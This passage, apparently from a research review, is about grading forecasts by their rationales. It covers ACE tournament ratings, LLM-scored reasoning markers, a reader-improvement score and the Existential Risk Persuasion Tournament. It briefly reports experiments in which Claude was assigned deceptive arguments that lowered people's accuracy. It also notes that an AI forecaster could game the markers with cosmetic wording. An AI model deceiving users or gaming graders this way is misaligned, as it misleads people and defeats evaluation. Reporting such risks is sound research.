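The quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues gives some evidence on what difference this makes, because about a third of its questions were short-term forecasts about politics, the economy and the weather. Nobody knew the answers to these yet, so the researchers counted a persuader as truthful when it argued for the answer that a two-week trend suggested. They report results with and without the forecasts, and the forecast column below is a rough estimate from the difference.

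| Effect of Claude's arguments | Questions with known answers | Forecasts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| People followed a truthful argument | 94% | 78% |
| People followed a deceptive argument | 40% | 57% |
| Change in accuracy from truthful arguments | +14 points | +9 points |
| Change in accuracy from deceptive arguments | −19 points | −7 points |

On questions with known answers, people were 54 points more likely to follow a truthful argument than a deceptive one. On forecasts, the gap was about 21 points. The effects on accuracy were smaller for forecasts, probably because the trend was often wrong, so arguing against it wasn't always misleading. If these estimates are roughly right, it is easier to talk people into a bad forecast than into a wrong fact, but doing so reduces their accuracy less.

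Forecasters also usually believe the number they report, unlike consultants who have to defend the wrong answer, and a bad forecast is often only somewhat wrong. Reporting 60% when the true probability is 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, and most of the argument for 60% may be sound. Experiments with assigned advocates therefore probably exaggerate how often judges meet a convincing argument for a very bad forecast. But they may also make bad arguments easier to spot, since an argument for a false answer has to contain a mistake.

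More trust in a forecast can also be useful. *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* reports two experiments in which forecasting software gave people a range for each forecast. Explanations increased people's stated trust in these ranges. People without that trust tended to narrow the ranges, which made the ranges less well calibrated. If an explanation stops people from making a good forecast worse, some of what looks like persuasion bias is useful. However, these experiments measured how people used the advice, not whether they could tell good forecasts from bad ones.

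No published experiment seems to have asked judges to grade the same unresolved forecasts with and without their rationales, then checked both sets of grades against the outcomes. Raters in the ACE tournament always saw the rationale but never the forecast probability. Yang and colleagues compared an LLM judge's ratings of forecast reasoning with human ratings on 170 events and found an average difference of 0.42 on a five-point scale. The LLM judge therefore rates much like human readers, but a persuasive rationale could mislead both.

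The missing experiment would need many questions. Suppose judges choose between forecasts of 70% and 80% when the true probability is 70%, and reading the rationales changes their choice on one question in five, always for the worse. Even then, an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the usual 5% significance level would require about 660 changed choices, or about 3,300 independent questions. Larger gaps between the forecasts would reduce that number. LLM judges could do the grading cheaply, since one fresh copy of a model can judge with the rationales shown and another with them hidden, so that neither has seen the other version.

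## Tournament records: how well ratings of rationales track accuracy

Without an experiment in which people grade forecasts with and without seeing the rationales, the best evidence on how well people grade forecasts comes from tournaments that recorded both ratings and outcomes. The last season of the ACE tournament produced 105,780 ratings of 9,831 rationales. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the accuracy of the forecasts, then tested whether a language model could extract more information from the same rationales.

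### Ratings from readers who couldn't see the number

The analysis included only yes-or-no questions and rationales with at least ten words and three ratings. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions, or about 11 ratings per rationale. The raters, who were forecasters themselves, used the CHAMPS KNOW checklist and couldn't see the accompanying probability.

Average ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07 for single forecasts. The correlation was 0.40 across the 141 forecasters who each had at least ten rated rationales. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-rated of two forecasts would be more accurate 52% of the time, and the higher-rated of two forecasters would be more accurate 63% of the time.

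For single forecasts, the ratings were useful only as a mild warning about those with the worst rationales. When the researchers sorted rationales into nine equal groups by rating, forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the recent crowd median by 0.10 Brier points on average, and those in the third-lowest group by 0.05. Within the middle three groups and within the top three, higher ratings made no detectable difference to accuracy.

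The raters often disagreed. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, scores correlated at 0.33 on average. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to "above three" or "three and below", pairs agreed 69% of the time, only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

This disagreement explains very little of the weak link between ratings and accuracy, because averaging 11 ratings removes most of its effect. If pairs of raters correlate at 0.33, the averages of two separate panels of 11 should correlate at about 0.84. Perfectly reliable ratings would then raise the correlation with accuracy only from 0.07 to 0.08. The averaged ratings were a fairly consistent measure of something other than the forecast's accuracy. An organiser with one grader instead of 11 should expect a correlation with accuracy of about 0.04.

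### What the raters rewarded

Length was one of the best predictors of a rationale's rating. The square root of word count, which gives each extra word less weight as the text grows, had a correlation of 0.62 with the average rating and −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast.

Raters favoured long rationales partly because the organisers asked them to judge usefulness, and a long rationale has more room for useful facts. Across the whole tournament, forecasters who wrote longer rationales also tended to be somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), so a rater who favours long rationales will pick better forecasters slightly more often than chance. This may partly explain why ratings tracked the accuracy of forecasters better than the accuracy of individual forecasts.

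To find out what else raters overweighted, the researchers fitted one regression to predict the ratings and another to predict accuracy. Both used length and 50 LLM-scored reasoning patterns as predictors.

| Feature of the rationale | Weight in predicting ratings | Weight in predicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Largest of all, positive | Small, negative |
| Mostly verifiable facts | Large, positive | Small |
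| Extreme confidence | Almost none | Largest of all, negative |

Raters recognised many signs of a good forecast but not which ones mattered most. They gave lower marks to vague generalities, gut feelings and oversimplified arguments, all of which were associated with worse forecasts. Across all the features, a feature's correlation with ratings and its correlation with accuracy were correlated at 0.45. But many features occur together, and after the regressions adjusted for this, the weights for ratings and the weights for accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

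The feature raters most overlooked was extreme confidence, as in rationales that say something "will" or "will not" happen or call it nearly certain. Raters could see such wording without seeing the probability. They neither rewarded it nor marked it down, although the experiments on confident advisers might lead us to expect them to reward it.

### Why every correlation is low for single forecasts

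Luck limits how well any indicator can predict the result of a single forecast. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 70% chance of happening and the crowd always says 80%. Half of the forecasts are accurate, at 70%, and half are overconfident, at 90%. On average, the accurate forecasts beat the crowd by 0.01 Brier points and the overconfident ones trail it by 0.03, a gap of 0.04. But each forecast's score relative to the crowd shifts by 0.20 depending on whether the event happens.

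In this tournament, an indicator that identified the better forecast every time would correlate with the results at only 0.21. If each forecaster always made the same kind of forecast, and we averaged their results over 30 independent questions, the indicator would correlate at 0.77.

The real limit depends on how predictable the questions are and how much the forecasts differ, so 0.21 isn't a benchmark for the ACE data. But the same effect appears there. A forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts.

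The measure for single forecasts uses only a person's first forecast on a question, while the forecaster-level measure follows the forecast for as long as the question stays open, so people score better on it if they update when news arrives. People who write careful rationales may also be more likely to keep paying attention, which would raise the forecaster-level correlation even if their first forecasts were no better.

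However, luck can't explain why human ratings tracked accuracy less well than a score built from the LLM's reading of the text did on the same forecasts. Across the 5,190 rated rationales, that score correlated with single-forecast accuracy at 0.23, more than three times the correlation for human ratings.

### What software can find in a rationale

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the rationales of the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The accurate group wrote longer rationales, averaging roughly 69 words against 47. They also expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, referred more to the past and used less emotional language. Phrases such as "it is likely" were associated with good forecasters, and phrases such as "it will be" with poor ones.

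Using the text alone, the best model tested could tell the top 100 forecasters from the bottom 100 about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% when almost all the forecasters were split into a top and a bottom half. Many people near the middle are about equally good, and luck probably put some of them in the wrong half because each made only about ten forecasts.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for habits of thought such as the use of comparison classes, meaning similar past cases. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's behaviour when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which is a first step toward estimating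 how often such launches happen.

The researchers trained a program to recognise this second kind of reasoning. Its scores correlated with forecaster-level accuracy at 0.18 among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament and at 0.32 in the ACE tournament. A measure of how much writers weighed conflicting considerations, using words like "however", correlated at 0.20 and 0.28 respectively. Some other cues were not reliable across tournaments. Tentative wording, for example, correlated with accuracy at 0.17 in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in the ACE tournament.

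In one ACE season, forecasters also ticked a box to report that they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of their rationales. Asking forecasters how they reasoned seems a poor substitute for reading the rationale.

These text measures were about as informative as a cognitive test. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of the research, lists tests of reasoning ability and political knowledge, most of which had correlations with accuracy between 0.1 and 0.3.

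### Explanation Quality Markers

In their 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues replaced the earlier word counts and specialised programs with an LLM that could interpret the text. They described 60 reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. The markers include use of base rates, confirmation bias, reliance on gut feeling, attention to the time left before the deadline, and close reading of the question's resolution rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each pattern as absent, partly present or clearly present. Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, less than a cent each.

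The researchers dropped ten markers that rarely appeared, then used a regression to combine the other 50 into one composite score. To avoid testing the regression on the data used to fit it, they fitted it on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the rest, rotating until they had covered every question. For forecaster-level accuracy, they split the forecasters in the same way.

The composite correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for a composite of 122 older text measures and word count. The researchers registered this comparison in advance, which makes it the firmest result in the paper. Their comparisons with human ratings and other indicators were exploratory.

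Among the individual markers with a clear statistical link to accuracy, 91% pointed in the direction the researchers had predicted when the analysis covered single forecasts, and 94% did when it covered forecasters. Some of the weights in the composite are harder to interpret. Extreme confidence counted heavily against a forecast, yet calling an outcome inevitable or impossible counted in its favour. These two descriptions overlap, so neither weight is very informative on its own.

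Like the human ratings, the markers were most useful for identifying weak forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues again sorted forecasts into nine equal groups, now by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd median by an average of 0.13 Brier points, and those in the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, accuracy also rose fastest at the bottom of the scale but kept improving further up.

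An organiser could use the composite to decide which forecasts need review. It would be much less useful for awarding a prize, because forecasts with the best rationales hardly differ in accuracy from those with good ones.

### Compared with a track record

To see how useful the markers are, the researchers compared them with other information an organiser might have. They fitted the composite on one ACE season and tested it on the next, using people who forecast in both. The table shows correlations with accuracy, averaged over three pairs of seasons. Smaller updates went with better accuracy.

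| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Explanation Quality Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For a single forecast, the markers were slightly better than the forecaster's record. For judging the forecaster, the record was clearly better. (The forecaster-level measure in this comparison also gave more weight to people who answered more questions, so some of these correlations may reflect steady participation as well as skill.)

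The markers' main advantage is that an organiser can use them on the first day, whereas a track record takes months to build and update sizes can't be measured until forecasters have updated. The study compared the indicators one at a time, so it doesn't show how much the markers would add for an organiser who already has track records.

These results also show roughly how much error a rating contains. Measured accuracy is partly luck, so each correlation with it is lower than the corresponding correlation with true skill. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, one analysis found that ACE forecasters' accuracy on a random half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half. If we take 0.75 as the reliability of the accuracy measure, the human ratings' correlation of 0.40 with measured accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.46 with true skill. For the same 141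 forecasters, the marker composite's correlation rises from 0.50 to about 0.58.

The typical error in a human rating would then be about 1.9 times the typical difference between forecasters, and the composite's error would be about 1.4 times that difference. For a newcomer with no resolved questions, the best estimate of skill would put about 21% of the weight on the human rating, or 33% on the composite, and the rest on the average forecaster's skill. These figures assume the newcomer has written at least ten rationales.

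Karvetski and colleagues also tested whether the markers could improve a crowd forecast. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, selected the best 10 or 20 according to one of the indicators, and compared their mean or median with that of all 30. Selecting people by their previous accuracy or their average marker score produced the clearest gains. Selecting forecasts by the marker score of the individual rationale helped little, even though this score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy.

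This is probably because the score is mostly useful for identifying bad forecasts, and most of those already have little effect on a median. If 29 people say 60% and one says 99%, removing the outlier lowers the mean from 61.3% to 60% but doesn't change the median.

The gains from average marker scores may be hard to reproduce in real time. The researchers averaged each person's scores over the whole season, so when they selected people for an early question, they used rationales those people hadn't written yet. An organiser could use last season's rationales instead, but would then usually also know how accurate each person was last season.

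### A second dataset

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, which resolved years before it was trained, so a score for "confirmation bias" could reflect hindsight. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the composite, without refitting it, to a forecasting experiment called Team Dynamics. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

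This experiment, by the Forecasting Research Institute, differed from the tournament in several ways. People forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events, giving a median and a range for each. Later they rated, from one to five, how much other people's rationales helped them update their own forecasts. The researchers ranked the forecasts on each question from most to least accurate.

The table compares both datasets. The last column shows how well the best weighted average of the ratings and the markers would do, as estimated from the study's correlations.

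| | Human ratings | Markers | Both (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The markers did nearly as well on the new questions as on the old ones, so hindsight probably wasn't the main source of their success. The human ratings changed much more. They tracked the accuracy of single forecasts better than the markers did, and they also separated good forecasts from very good ones, which the markers couldn't do reliably. They were still clearly worse than the markers at tracking the accuracy of individual forecasters.

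There are several possible reasons why these ratings tracked accuracy better. Answers to "did this help you update?" may be more closely related to accuracy than ratings of how well a rationale follows a checklist. Scores for forecasts of quantities also depend less on luck than scores for yes-or-no forecasts, since a near miss still earns a good score. Karvetski and colleagues don't say whether these raters could see the forecasts. If they could, the improvement may have come from the forecasts rather than the rationales.

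The lead of 0.19 over 0.16 is also uncertain, although the researchers report it as highly significant. The comparison covers 42,809 rationales but only 24 questions, and everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so a few surprising outcomes could have produced the difference.

The square root of word count still correlated strongly with human ratings, at 0.53, a higher correlation than for any of the markers. Both groups of raters favoured longer rationales, although they had different instructions and answered different questions about a decade apart.

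The markers' weights may not suit intelligence reports as well. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from such reports and converted verbal probabilities like "likely" into numbers for 2,013 of them. The forecasts were very well calibrated on the whole, but underconfident. The ACE composite gives rationales lower scores for extreme confidence, which makes sense when forecasters are overconfident. When analysts are too cautious, the same rule could penalize some of the best forecasts. An agency that graded its reports against its own standards for reasoning could compare those grades with accuracy scores like these and fit its own weights.

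### The language model saw the probability

The comparison between human raters and the LLM in the ACE data was uneven because the LLM's instructions included the forecast, which the human raters never saw. Suppose two people write the same sentence, "There is no sign of a deal and only a month left", but one forecasts 2% and the other 40%. If the true probability is 5%, the second forecast's expected Brier score is about 0.12 higher (worse). A rater who can't see the forecasts has to give both rationales the same rating, while an LLM that is given them can detect that 40% doesn't fit the text.

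Ratings made without seeing the probability therefore can't reflect the part of accuracy that depends on turning an argument into a number. Some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 must come from this, but nobody knows how much. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of the LLM's instructions, such as shuffling the markers, but none removed the probability. Rescoring the 5,190 rated rationales with the number hidden would cost about $40 at their prices and would show how much of the LLM's result came from the text alone.

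The composite gave its largest positive weight, for both single forecasts and forecasters, to agreement between forecast and rationale, which suggests that the forecast probability mattered. This marker requires that the outcome described as most likely has the highest probability, and that the uncertainty in the text matches the size of the number. Nearly all rationales showed some agreement, so the signal must come largely from the minority where agreement was weak or missing.

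Strict separation hides this signal from everyone. An organiser can recover it by having raters grade the text first, then showing them the probability and asking whether the two fit. Alternatively, the organiser can keep the probability hidden, ask each rater what probability the text seems to imply, and subtract that from the one the forecaster reported. In the example, raters might put the sentence about the deal at 5%, leaving a gap of 3 points for one forecaster and 35 for the other.

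When Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each marker separately, it found clear evidence of a mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 out of 500 cases. It did not show this tendency when it scored all 60 markers together, perhaps because the list also included the opposite marker, for agreement. Organisers should test a mismatch detector on rationales that people have already checked before relying on it.

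### When the markers start to count

None of the ACE forecasters wrote their rationales to score well with GPT-4o. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that those who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project had no specific incentive to write rationales, and may have written them mostly as notes for themselves. Such notes are fairly reliable evidence of how someone thinks. If the markers affected a grade, forecasters could add a base rate, insert a "however" and delete the word "certainly" without changing how they reached the number. An AI forecaster could easily do this in every rationale.

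The human ratings may already have had this problem. They appear to be the ones Chang and colleagues used to grade the process and hybrid groups, so some writers were probably trying to earn high ratings. That would make the comparison with the markers uneven in a second way, since nobody had tailored the texts to the LLM.

Two results from the tournament show that rationales can change without much change in accuracy. In the first, the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to take a course in probabilistic reasoning or not. Among forecasters new to a season, the 214 who took it used more statistical reasoning and more facts than the 199 who didn't, even after Karvetski and colleagues adjusted for the length of their rationales, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and the 2022 study by Karvetski and colleagues,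 with a larger sample, found that trained forecasters were slightly more accurate. Still, an organiser who judged the course only by these changes in the rationales would have been more confident that it worked than the accuracy results justified.

The second result comes from the 2022 study's figures for the forecasters Chang and colleagues graded on process. Accuracy is in standardised units, and higher is better.

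| Trained forecasters in the last season | Average words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no process grade | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Individuals, process grade | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Individuals, hybrid grade | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| Teams, no process grade | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Teams, process grade | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| Teams, hybrid grade | 68.4 | 0.22 |

Forecasters graded only on process wrote the most, over a third more than those with no process grade, but were the least accurate of the three groups among both individuals and teams. Those in the hybrid groups also wrote more than forecasters with no process grade, and were at least as accurate. A reader who judged skill by length would therefore have wrongly ranked the process groups first.

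Some markers are probably harder to fake than others. Anyone can soften their wording, but a claim that something has happened in four of the last 20 years takes research, and a grader can check it. To keep the markers informative, an organiser can leave them out of the reward and use them only to choose which forecasts to examine more closely.

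## Scoring a rationale by whether it makes readers more accurate

In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose scoring a rationale by how much more accurate readers' forecasts become after reading it. This improvement is much harder to fake than a careful-sounding rationale.

### The reader-improvement score

Each reader gives a probability p before reading the rationale and a new probability p + Δ afterwards. When the question resolves, the organiser subtracts the reader's second Brier score from the first and averages the result over all N readings:

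Score = (1/N) × Σ [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a rationale moves a reader from 0.40 to 0.55. If the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.2025, and the writer gains 0.1575 points. If it doesn't happen, the reader's score rises from 0.16 to 0.3025, and the writer loses 0.1425 points.

The writer's expected score is 2Δ(t − m), where t is the true probability and m is the midpoint between the reader's two forecasts. The midpoint here is 0.475, so the expected score is positive if the true probability is above that.

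This separates helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, which a rating can't do. In the interest-rate example, suppose the true probability of a cut is 80% and two readers start at 75%. One reads the two polished pages and drops to 65%, while the other reads the two lines about inflation and rises to 80%. The longer rationale moved its reader twice as far, but its expected score is −0.02, compared with +0.0025 for the shorter one.

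The score also discourages exaggeration, at least in principle. A writer who believes 70% and has a reader at 40% expects to gain 0.09 by bringing the reader to 70%, but only 0.05 by bringing the reader to 90%. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasters who want a carbon tax and are tempted to overstate how fast extreme weather will worsen. If their readers believed them and became less accurate, the forecasters would lose points.

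Sceptical readers bring back some of the temptation to exaggerate. If readers move only halfway toward the probability a writer argues for, the writer has to argue for 100% to move them from 40% to 70%. Those readers end up with the right probability, but the rationale misleads anyone who takes it at face value.

This scoring can also distort the writer's own forecast if readers see it. Suppose the organiser adds the reader-improvement score, at full weight, to the writer's accuracy score, and readers move halfway toward the writer's number. The writer who believes 70% then gets the best expected score by reporting 76%. Hiding the number from readers removes this incentive.

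### What the score still needs

The score can't be calculated until the question resolves, so it can't serve as an interim grade. Karger and colleagues treat accuracy on resolved questions as the safeguard for the whole exercise, because one team could win the persuasion contest while making the other team's forecasts worse.

This method also requires readers who haven't already seen the argument. If the first rationale moves a reader from 40% to 70%, a second one with the same argument will score nothing, even if it is better written. A rationale also scores nothing for confirming a correct forecast, although it may have stopped the reader from making a mistake later. To compare writers fairly, an organiser would have to assign rationales to readers at random.

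Readers may also respond to the number rather than the argument, or to news that arrived in the meantime. An organiser could show some readers only the number. Suppose readers at 40% move to 50% when they see the number alone and to 55% when they also see the rationale. The rationale deserves credit only for the last five points, which score +0.0475 if the event happens and −0.0525 if it doesn't. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 85% of updates made readers more accurate, but the experiment lacked this kind of comparison, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the rationales.

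Luck is as serious a problem here as it is for ordinary Brier scores. If the true probability is 55%, moving a reader from 40% to 55% improves their Brier score by 0.0225 on average, but the standard deviation of that improvement is about 0.15 on a single question. It takes about 176 independent questions for the average improvement to equal two standard errors. Adding readers doesn't solve this, because their scores on a question all depend on the same outcome.

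Readers need a reason to avoid both dismissing good arguments and accepting bad ones. Karger and colleagues propose a "hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament" in which teams exchange explanations and have equal incentives to avoid both mistakes. They also suggest running such contests again after the events, with teams explaining why their forecasts succeeded or failed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

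The closest thing to a field test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the call for participants, asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

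Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
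4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again.

Participants gave both probabilities and rationales at every stage, and their writing came to more than five million words.

The organisers rewarded different parts of this work in different ways.

| What participants produced | How the organisers rewarded it |
|---|---|
| Short-run forecasts | Bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, from money held in escrow |
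| Their own long-run forecasts | No accuracy reward |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say about long-run risks | Rewards for matching those groups' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) |
| Rationales | Bonuses for persuasive rationales, combined with accurate predictions of others' forecasts |

The organisers deliberately did not reward long-run accuracy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to make people care about a $10 payment that depends on what happens in 2100. For extinction questions, hardly anyone would be alive to receive the payment if the event happened. The organisers therefore asked for people's own beliefs without an incentive, and used the predictions of other people's views as a comparison.

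How they judged the rationales is less clear. Their stated goal was close to what the reader-improvement score measures. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and the call for participants referred to persuading others "in the right direction". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, but it gives no rule for measuring persuasiveness.

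A persuasion bonus couldn't depend on the outcomes of questions about 2050 or 2100, so it had to depend on something else, such as how much readers changed their forecasts or what someone thought of the text. Requiring writers to accurately predict what other participants think doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't test whether the writers helped anyone think better.

That requirement may also have favoured one side. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. A bonus that required both skills would therefore tend to go to less worried people, even if both sides wrote equally good rationales. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting other superforecasters, because many of them already knew each other.

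### Few minds changed

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Morris, in a post written with the institute, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions with the widest initial disagreement, such as extinction caused by AI. The peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

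A rationale that doesn't change any reader's forecast gets a reader-improvement score of zero, whether its argument is right or wrong. Forecasts changed little in the tournament, at least on the questions the organisers cared about most, so the score would have little to measure there.

Even a persuasive argument about extinction would have earned its writer very little. An expert who moved a superforecaster from 1% to 6% would lose 0.0035 if humanity survived and gain 0.0965 if it didn't. Karger and colleagues also allow for a logarithmic score, which would make both figures larger. But that score still couldn't show before 2100 who was right, and survival would be only weak evidence against a forecast of 6%.

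Forecasts moved more on some other questions. Experts initially forecast a much higher cost than superforecasters did for the most expensive AI training run by 2030, then lowered their forecasts after discussion. If the true figure turns out to be above the experts' first forecasts, the arguments that persuaded them to go lower will have made them less accurate.

The lack of convergence makes persuasion bias look less dangerous than it did in the quiz experiments. Quiz takers often followed a chatbot's deceptive arguments, but the XPT's participants had already written down their own forecasts and reasons, and months of argument from well-informed opponents barely moved them on the main questions. A grader who makes a forecast before reading anyone else's rationale might be similarly hard to sway. But the two XPT groups were so far apart that they can't both have been close to the truth,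 so a grader who is hard to sway isn't necessarily accurate.

### What the first resolved questions add

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (this count seems to treat each deadline as a separate question). In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

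These results show where persuasion would have helped, though they don't directly measure the value of the rationales. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. The last column is the reader-improvement score a rationale would have earned by moving a typical superforecaster to the experts' probability.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Score for persuading a superforecaster |
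|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | +0.20 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | +0.30 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% | +0.32 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | +0.12 |

On climate technology, deferring to the experts in the same way would have made superforecasters less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. An organiser who rewarded experts only for changing superforecasters' minds would have encouraged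 better forecasts about AI but worse ones about climate technology.

Two equally accurate groups can also become more accurate by moving toward each other's forecasts, even without good arguments, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. If the forecasts are 10% and 25%, moving halfway from one to the other improves the score by about 0.006 on average. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. An organiser measuring what the rationales contributed would have to subtract the gain that comes from combining forecasts.

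Despite months of written argument, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. Participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This gap doesn't show that the debates improved accuracy, because the two groups also differed in skill, knowledge and time spent.

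A more informative analysis would compare each person's forecasts before and after they read other people's arguments. The tournament collected forecasts at every stage, so the organisers could do this for the 38 resolved questions. The analysis would still lack a group that kept forecasting without reading any arguments, and 38 questions are too few to judge individual writers. Morris describes a plan to look for the kinds of argument that went with accurate forecasts. That would resemble the studies of ACE rationales and show which writers were accurate rather than which rationales helped readers.

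The institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. A participant's accuracy so far on AI benchmarks or hydrogen prices gives readers little extra reason to trust that participant's argument about 2100.

### Participants' complaints and the organisers' replies

Several participants doubted that the debates gave arguments a fair chance. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. This participant thought many of the other notes seemed hastily written, and suggested teams of three to five people instead of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third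 wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

A rationale can't improve a reader's forecast if the reader never opens it or the writer has to leave out the best evidence. Despite the rewards, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to one commenter. Participants had been working for months by the time the two groups met, and posting in the forum was optional. Others thought the debate was spread too thinly across 59 questions. One biology expert couldn't make a full case for the danger of engineered pathogens, partly because the tournament restricted the sharing of hazardous information.

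In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger answers the complaint about engagement by pointing to a follow-up project on AI risk, in which 22 people, some very concerned and some sceptical, each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their forecasts hardly converged. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

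This is a reasonable answer to the claim that people needed more time. It is weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed sharply. The concerned group put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and people with such firm views may be unusually hard to persuade.

Morris and the institute accept that the format may have contributed to the stalemate, and describe a stricter one. In it, each side would have to show it understands an argument before rebutting it. This would also ensure that readers had understood a rationale before the organiser measured its effect. The two sides would also agree in advance on short-run questions whose answers would change their minds. The follow-up project tried to find such questions, but participants expected even the best one to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

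## How AI forecasting benchmarks and training treat the two

The best-known benchmarks for AI forecasters rank them only on their probabilities, however much reasoning the models write. Developers often train forecasting models similarly, with rewards that depend only on outcomes. A few projects also grade the reasoning, so researchers can check how far the two kinds of grade agree and whether rewarding good reasoning helps.

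### Two rankings of the same models

Prophet Arena, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ranks some of the same models both by their forecast probabilities and by graders' judgments of their rationales. Its questions come from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices, so differences between forecasts come from how the models weigh the evidence. The Brier scores below cover 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport.

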